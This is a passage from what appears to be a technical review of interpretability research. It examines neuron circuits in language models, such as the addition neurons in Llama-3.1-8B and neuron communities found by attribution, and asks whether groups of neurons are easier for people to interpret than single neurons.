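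The attribution method, RelP, treats each nonlinear step as linear for the given input, then calculates gradients in one backward pass. This simplification affects only the ranking of neurons, since the final tests run the original model. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on sentences not used to find them. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, although a neuron counts once for each word position where it appears in a circuit. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality.

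A circuit of 100 neurons is small compared with the model, but Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are much more numerous, with about 100,000 needed among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

#### From Dallas to Austin

They also examined questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. They used attribution to select 257 neurons for this question, then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters. The "Texas" cluster has only two neurons. The other clusters include "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

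Multiplying a cluster's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". With the Texas cluster suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but not Texas's. This would be expected if the cluster's two neurons carry the intermediate step, and is unlikely to result from general damage. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand from 257 and chose a separate factor for each cluster, so the results don't show that only these clusters matter.

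A single neuron could also have a large effect. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The group with the best-understood internal workings is the set of addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found it in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) while studying questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months as one might expect.

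Researchers searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that encode the answer. They tested each set by copying one prompt's values along those directions into another prompt and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. Even when the model gave the wrong month, its internal sum was often right.

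The relevant calculation takes place in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons there by how much of their outgoing weight vector d lies along the answer directions, which form the columns of a matrix R:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only along these directions. With 16 directions in a stream 4,096 numbers wide, a random vector would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. All but one of the neurons selected for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

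Removing these 28 neurons made most additions wrong, whereas setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut accuracy only from 95% to 86%. Most of the remaining errors were in sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded a few neurons that help with those.

#### How the neurons work together

The 28 neurons form clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum on a circle of a different size (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). On the circle of size 5, each step of 1 is a turn of 72°, so 22 has the same position as 2, at 144°. On the circle of size 2, all even numbers share one position. A number that is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 2, and the larger circles help to identify the tens.

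Each neuron in a cluster adds an arrow to the cluster's circle. The neuron's outgoing weights fix the arrow's line, while the arrow's length and sign depend on the neuron's activation. For 18 + 4, the arrows in the size-5 cluster add up to an arrow at about 144°. The answer comes from this sum, so describing one neuron would explain only part of the calculation.

The smallest cluster has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. As predicted from the pair's role, setting both to zero made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14.

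Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. To steer answers along the circles, they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

### Searching ten million prompts

In all these studies, a researcher first chose a task. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons that the model uses repeatedly, then asked what the groups do. To check their attribution method, they applied it to the arithmetic questions. The 40 highest-ranked neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays, so the method finds many of the right neurons but not all.

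The search has three steps.

**Attribution.** For each of ten million prompts, taken mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, they scored every neuron at the last token by

a = |h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

where ŷ is the model's most likely next token and h the neuron's activation. They kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, for a total of 150 per prompt. Gradients of log p become small when the model is already confident, but they shrink by the same factor, 1 − p(ŷ), for every neuron. This does not affect the ranking.

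They counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together on these lists, and converted each count to a z-score to correct for neurons that appear often. They then linked the pairs with high enough scores in a graph.

**Communities.** The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into groups, which Shilov and colleagues call communities. The algorithm's objective adds up the weights of the links inside each group and subtracts a constant γ for every pair of members. Suppose neurons A and B have a link of weight 300, B and C also 300, and A and C 40. With γ = 128, all three together score 640 − 384 = 256 and A and B alone score 172, so the three stay together. With γ = 256, the three score −128 and the pair scores 44, so C separates. Shilov and colleagues used six values of γ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

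### Three tests of a group

Up to this point, a group is only a list of neurons that often have high attributions together. To find out whether it matters for a particular prediction, Shilov and colleagues changed the activations at the last token and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, where p(t) is the probability before the change and q(t) is the probability after it. KL is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token before the change, KL is −ln q for that token, so it reaches 0.2 when the token's probability falls to 82% and 0.7 when the probability falls to 50%.

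They tested each group on new prompts, within a chosen set of layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required KL |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

The method leaves the 17 "always on" neurons out of its groups. Layer necessity is meant to prevent meaningless passes of the sufficiency test, since any group will pass if the prediction doesn't depend on the chosen layers.

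A group is sufficient here if the model can still make the prediction without the other MLP neurons in the group's layers. The group could not produce the prediction alone, because it still relies on attention and all the other layers, which continue to work normally.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

One group makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top answer is "essential" with the group and "crucial" without it. The group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

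To see how reliably the group does this, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They focused on six of the group's neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 |

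These layers have 86,016 neurons, and keeping only ten of them preserves most predictions. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing only the six important ones damaged predictions more than removing nearly all the neurons, presumably because some of the remaining neurons then pushed the prediction in the wrong direction. Predictions for a few prompts hardly changed, such as "to give you an", where the common phrase probably makes "example" likely anyway.

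#### How much each neuron matters

The researchers then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. They removed the other neurons in those layers, except for the four that are always on.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
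| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers much of the effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group barely changes the effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting": the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other.

For example, suppose that without the group, words starting with a vowel are 3 points behind the others, and that its six neurons add 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points to the vowel words. The probability of a word starting with a vowel is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the number of points by which the vowel words are ahead, negative if they are behind.

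| Neurons kept | Lead | Probability of a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 9 | 99.99% |
| All except the strongest | 5 | 99.3% |
| Only the strongest | 1 | 73% |
| None | −3 | 5% |

These neurons are redundant, so removing them one at a time would make each seem unimportant. Similar redundancy could explain why removing a French neuron from a large model did little damage, though nobody has shown this.

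Other groups are less redundant. Seven neurons help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of them raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron may account for most of the group's causal effect.

### How many predictions the groups explain

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The random baseline is the shuffled groups from the earlier comparison of ranking methods. It reached about 3%, though that run used only one million prompts.

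| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer explained | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, by a group of at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |

"Explained" refers only to those layers' contribution to the prediction. On nearly 90% of prompts, no group explained even one layer. Shuffled groups, which have no reason to share a function, achieved almost 30% as much coverage as the real ones, so passing the tests on a few prompts is weak evidence that a group is a real unit. The evidence is much stronger for a group like the one for "an", which passes on thousands of prompts that share an obvious property.

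#### What the groups do

A language model classified 5,281 of the groups by comparing the predictions with and without them.

| Function | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or promoting particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topics | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
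| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most groups deal with phrases and tokens. One promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" is coming, and another, with only two neurons, suppresses the word "fraction". Few groups concern topics such as football or abstract algebra, which are closer to what people usually mean by a concept. Grammar groups are rare but apply very widely. Shilov and colleagues treat these categories as illustrative, since the automatic labels may be wrong or too broad.

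The mixture is partly due to the method, which scores neurons by their effect on the next token and so favours groups that promote particular words. A neuron that responds to the topic of a paragraph could easily influence many later words without ranking in the top five for any of them.

#### What the search can miss

The method examines only the last token of each prompt. If some neurons process the numbers in "2+5=" at earlier positions and others add them at the end, the search can't connect the two sets. The groups found at any one value of γ also can't overlap, and pooling the results across values only partly makes up for this.

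The results also depend on the choice of texts and settings. The best single value of γ covered 5.7% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for all six values together. Rare behaviours may not appear often enough to produce strong links, and attribution can miss neurons that can substitute for one another. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain.

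## Tests of whether groups are easier to understand than neurons

A group of neurons can detect a concept or control an output and still be hard for a person to understand. Whether groups are easier to understand than single neurons is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as understanding.

### What "more interpretable" can mean

In the weakest sense, a unit is interpretable if people who look at the inputs that activate it agree on what it responds to. A harder test is whether they can predict how strongly it will respond to inputs they have not seen. Both tests concern what activates the unit. A third test is whether a description predicts the unit's effects, such as which answers will change if someone removes it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) also distinguishes what activates a neuron from its effects on the output, and notes that rigorous tests of those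 effects need different methods.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a unit responds only to brown dogs, and the nine images that activate it most all show brown dogs. If everyone labels the unit "dog", they agree perfectly, but they will wrongly predict that it responds to white dogs. The neuron h3 from the extended two-neuron network would pass the first two tests but fail the third.

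Testing both naming and prediction takes a lot of time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five images that strongly activated a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, wrote down the concept, and then predicted whether activations would be low, medium or high. The study covered only two features, leafless branches and bodies of water, and took participants 25 minutes on average. Studies that compare many units therefore tend to use simpler tasks.

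### Principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. Each principal component is a very large group, because it gives every neuron in the layer a weight.

For each neuron or component, the researchers chose points between its lowest and highest values and found the image patches whose activation vectors were closest to each point. In the right order, these patches should show something changing gradually, such as stripes becoming wider. The 22 participants saw each row of patches in two versions, one in order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. Someone guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

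Dey and colleagues found that in every layer, participants did better on average with components than with neurons. The gaps were largest in the second convolutional layer and in two layers near the output, fc1 and fc2. But participants never had to name what was changing or predict an activation, so the study tests only whether people can see some kind of order.

The choice of patches may also favour components. Closeness between patches is measured by the distance between their activations across the whole layer, and one of the layer's 4,096 neurons contributes little to that distance, so moving along its axis may barely change which patches are closest. A high-variance component has a much larger influence.

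#### Completeness

Dey and colleagues also wanted explanations to be complete, meaning that they accurately reflect what the network does. In fc1, the first 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in activations, while it took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons, about two thirds of the layer, to account for the same share.

Single neurons can't account for more variance than the same number of PCA patterns, because PCA finds the patterns that account for the most variance. Only the size of the gap is informative, and the measure exaggerates it by leaving out how well one neuron predicts the others. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the first component accounts for (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the total variance. The measure counts only 50% for a single neuron, but using that neuron to linearly predict the other would add 0.8²/2, or 32%,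 for a total of 82%.

In most layers, removing the components with the highest variance also lowered accuracy on ImageNet more than removing the neurons with the highest variance. The network evidently uses these components. But taking out 42 components removes far more of the layer's activity than taking out 42 neurons, so we would expect a larger drop in accuracy. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of variance in both cases.

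Principal components also aren't necessarily the best groups. For *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), the same researchers built 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require patterns to be at right angles to each other, recovered all three. Nonnegative matrix factorization recovered none of them.

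### A larger study with matched images

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who met their criteria. They started with 80 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to find ten weighted groups of neurons in the same layer. They kept the group that was most often strongest on those images.

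Each participant completed nine practice trials and then 40 test trials, either all on neurons or all on groups. In each trial, nine images on the right strongly activated the neuron or group being tested, and nine on the left did not. The participant had to decide which of two images in the middle belonged with those on the right.

This task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In that study, experts and lay people did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

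People can sometimes solve the task without understanding the unit. In one trial, the images on the left made it clear that the neuron was not a monkey detector. That was enough to choose the right answer, even though it was hard to say what the images on the right had in common. For their second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose the images on the left from the same ImageNet categories as those on the right, or from related ones.

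| Experiment | Neurons | NMF groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but people did fairly well with neurons too. If participants know the answer on some trials and guess on the rest, an accuracy of 76.2% means they know it 52% of the time, and 85.1% means 70%. Matching the categories did not remove the groups' advantage, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain it. However, Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the matching had only partly worked.

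#### Depth and size

Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of groups increases with depth. Accuracy on groups rose with depth in both ResNet50 and VGG16, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. The correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. But these results don't establish that the trends for groups and neurons differ, since a rough test that treats them as independent samples gives p-values of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.34 for VGG16. In AlexNet, the largest gaps were in one early layer and two late ones, so the evidence for an effect of depth is weak.

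The groups were large. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each group's weights were, on a scale from 0 (equal weights on all neurons) to 1 (all the weight on one neuron). The averages were 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a group with equal weights on about 195 neurons and none on the rest would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 166 would score 0.45.

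ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16 when people saw groups (85.1% against 81.5%), but not when they saw neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50. Its groups are more spread out, but a layer can spread features over several neurons without superposition, as the rotated features showed.

#### Why the groups may have done better

Some of the groups' advantage may come from being more specific. Suppose a neuron responds to vehicles, and the most common group among its top images responds to trams. Nine trams look more alike than nine vehicles, so people will probably do better with the group even if the neuron has one clear meaning. The comparison also leaves out the other nine groups, which someone might need in order to explain the rest of the neuron's behaviour.

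The study illustrated each unit only with images that strongly activated it, and these could include images that NMF had used to find the group. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that a very high activation threshold gives only a partial view of what a neuron recognises.

Colin and colleagues used activation times gradient to check that the groups mattered to the network. By this estimate, groups and neurons had a similar influence on the output in ResNet50, and groups had slightly more in VGG16. But participants did not have to predict any effects. A 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that predicting the results of an intervention is harder than matching images. People had to say which of two image patches would change a neuron's activation more if covered. They were right 60% of the time without example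 images and 66–68% with them.

### From images to text

These results may not carry over to language models. People can compare nine images at a glance, but nine passages take time to read, and the relevant pattern may be a single token or depend on a whole paragraph. The NMF method also requires non-negative activations, which rules out the MLP neurons of many current language models.

There is little direct evidence from human raters. Colin and colleagues mention a comparison by Bricken and colleagues in which one of the researchers rated 162 neurons and SAE features, using examples from across their activation range, and found the features substantially easier to interpret. Covering the whole range strengthens the test, but it had only one rater and used a one-layer model.

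Features that are easier to describe are also not necessarily better at detecting concepts. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests of general concepts, single neurons slightly outperformed transcoder features on average.

### Matches that arise by chance

The groups in the two human studies came from fixed rules. If researchers instead search for groups that match a concept, some will match by accident. Suppose 20 passages include ten with the concept and ten without, and each candidate unit is active on half of all passages at random. A unit then matches the concept on all 20 passages with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For one layer of GPT-2 XL, this gives:

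| Candidates | Number | Expected perfect matches |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 6,400 | 0.006 |
| Pairs | 20.5 million | 20 |
| Sets of three | 43.7 billion | 42,000 |

Weights add more freedom to fit the labels. A threshold on a weighted sum of ten neurons can reproduce any labelling of 11 inputs, apart from unusual coincidences in the activations, and half of all possible labellings of 22 inputs. For a single neuron, the corresponding numbers are 2 and 4 inputs. A perfect fit on a few examples is therefore much weaker evidence for a group than for a neuron.

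People can introduce a similar bias when they interpret the results. Dey and colleagues (2020) warned that someone who expects a particular change along a row of pictures is more likely to see it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Automatic scoring lets researchers test far more units than people could score by hand. Most automatic scores come from the describe-and-predict procedure that OpenAI used in 2023. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores would be lower for networks that had learned nothing.

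They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a model with random weights except in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into token scores
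- the model as it was before training
- a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector every time the token occurs

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens highlighted and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

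In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained one. Other common measures, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilt the activations, were also often similar for the trained and random versions.

A random network still responds consistently to the same token, so an SAE can find a feature that "the word cat" describes accurately. The control removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure already present in text, or even amplify it. Their experiments with toy models gave some support to both explanations.

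#### What the scores missed

The trained and random models did differ in what their features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is a token's share of the feature's total activity in its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

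Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that the features reflect something the network learned, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. They also cite work on chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, so the problem may be worse for text than for other data.

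The experiment did not compare SAE features with neurons, but its random-model baseline would be useful for such a comparison. Suppose features score 0.80 and neurons 0.65 in a trained model, and 0.78 and 0.63 in a random one. The features' descriptions may be accurate, but because features lead by 0.15 in both models, the lead is not evidence that training organised the network into groups.

### Steering with groups found without labels

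AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. Simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. Prompting, which means asking the model in words to include the concept, gave the best results.

Prompting doesn't explain a hidden layer, so its success isn't an argument for neurons over groups. Difference-in-means is a more relevant comparison because it also produces a weighted combination of activations. It detected concepts better than SAEs in AxBench, but it needs labelled examples of the concept. With an SAE, someone instead has to choose a feature whose description seems to fit. If the chosen feature steers badly, the SAE may have no good feature for the concept, the description may be wrong, or the feature may detect the concept but have little effect on the output.

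Labelled examples are therefore usually worth using when researchers know which concept they want. Groups found without labels are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but a benchmark with a fixed list of concepts can't measure discovery well. The steering results of Shafran and colleagues also showed that lacking labels is not always a handicap.

### Controls for a fair comparison

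A fair test could, for example, use the three mixed neurons that were active on the word for "red" in Gemma 3 4B. It would check whether a weighted combination of the three is easier to understand than the neurons are separately.

#### Random groups of equal size

The baseline should be other sets of three neurons from the same layer that are active about as often, with weights and descriptions produced by the same procedure. If the researchers found the "red" group by searching a million candidates, the baseline should be the best of a million random candidates. Zhou and colleagues used a version of this control, random mixtures, and Shilov and colleagues used a stricter one, shuffled groups.

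#### Descriptions of equal length

Describing a group of three neurons as "red" takes fewer words than listing everything the neurons respond to, but it also explains less. A test should therefore allow the same total length for both descriptions, such as 30 words for the group and 30 for the three neurons combined. Each neuron's description could include several weighted concepts, as in *Linear explanations for individual neurons*. Both descriptions should be used to predict the same thing, such as the activations of all three neurons. Otherwise, a very narrow group could score better just because its own activation is easy to predict.

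The description of a group should also list its neurons. In the three-neuron code for A, B and C, describing the neurons takes six concept names ("A or C", "A or B" and "B or C"). Describing the groups takes only three concept names, but each group also needs a list of two neurons. When the concepts occur separately, both descriptions predict the activations exactly. Groups save space here only if naming a concept takes more words than naming a neuron.

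#### Held-out inputs

Researchers should find the group using one set of texts, describe it using another and test the description on a third, preferably from a different source. The test should include passages that activate the group weakly, as well as near misses. If the description is "the colour red", near misses would include "pink", "orange" and "red tape". Random passages would rarely contain any of these, so the description could do well on random passages even if the group responded to colours in general.

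#### Interventions

Before removing anything, the researchers should write down which outputs the description predicts will change. If the description "red" is right, removing the group's contribution should spoil translations of the word for "red" but not of the word for "blue". They should also remove each neuron separately, as well as random groups whose removal changes the layer's activations by the same amount. If removing one neuron spoils "red" as much as removing the whole group does, and leaves "blue" intact, the group isn't needed to explain the effect. If removing the group spoils "blue" as well, "red" is too narrow a description.
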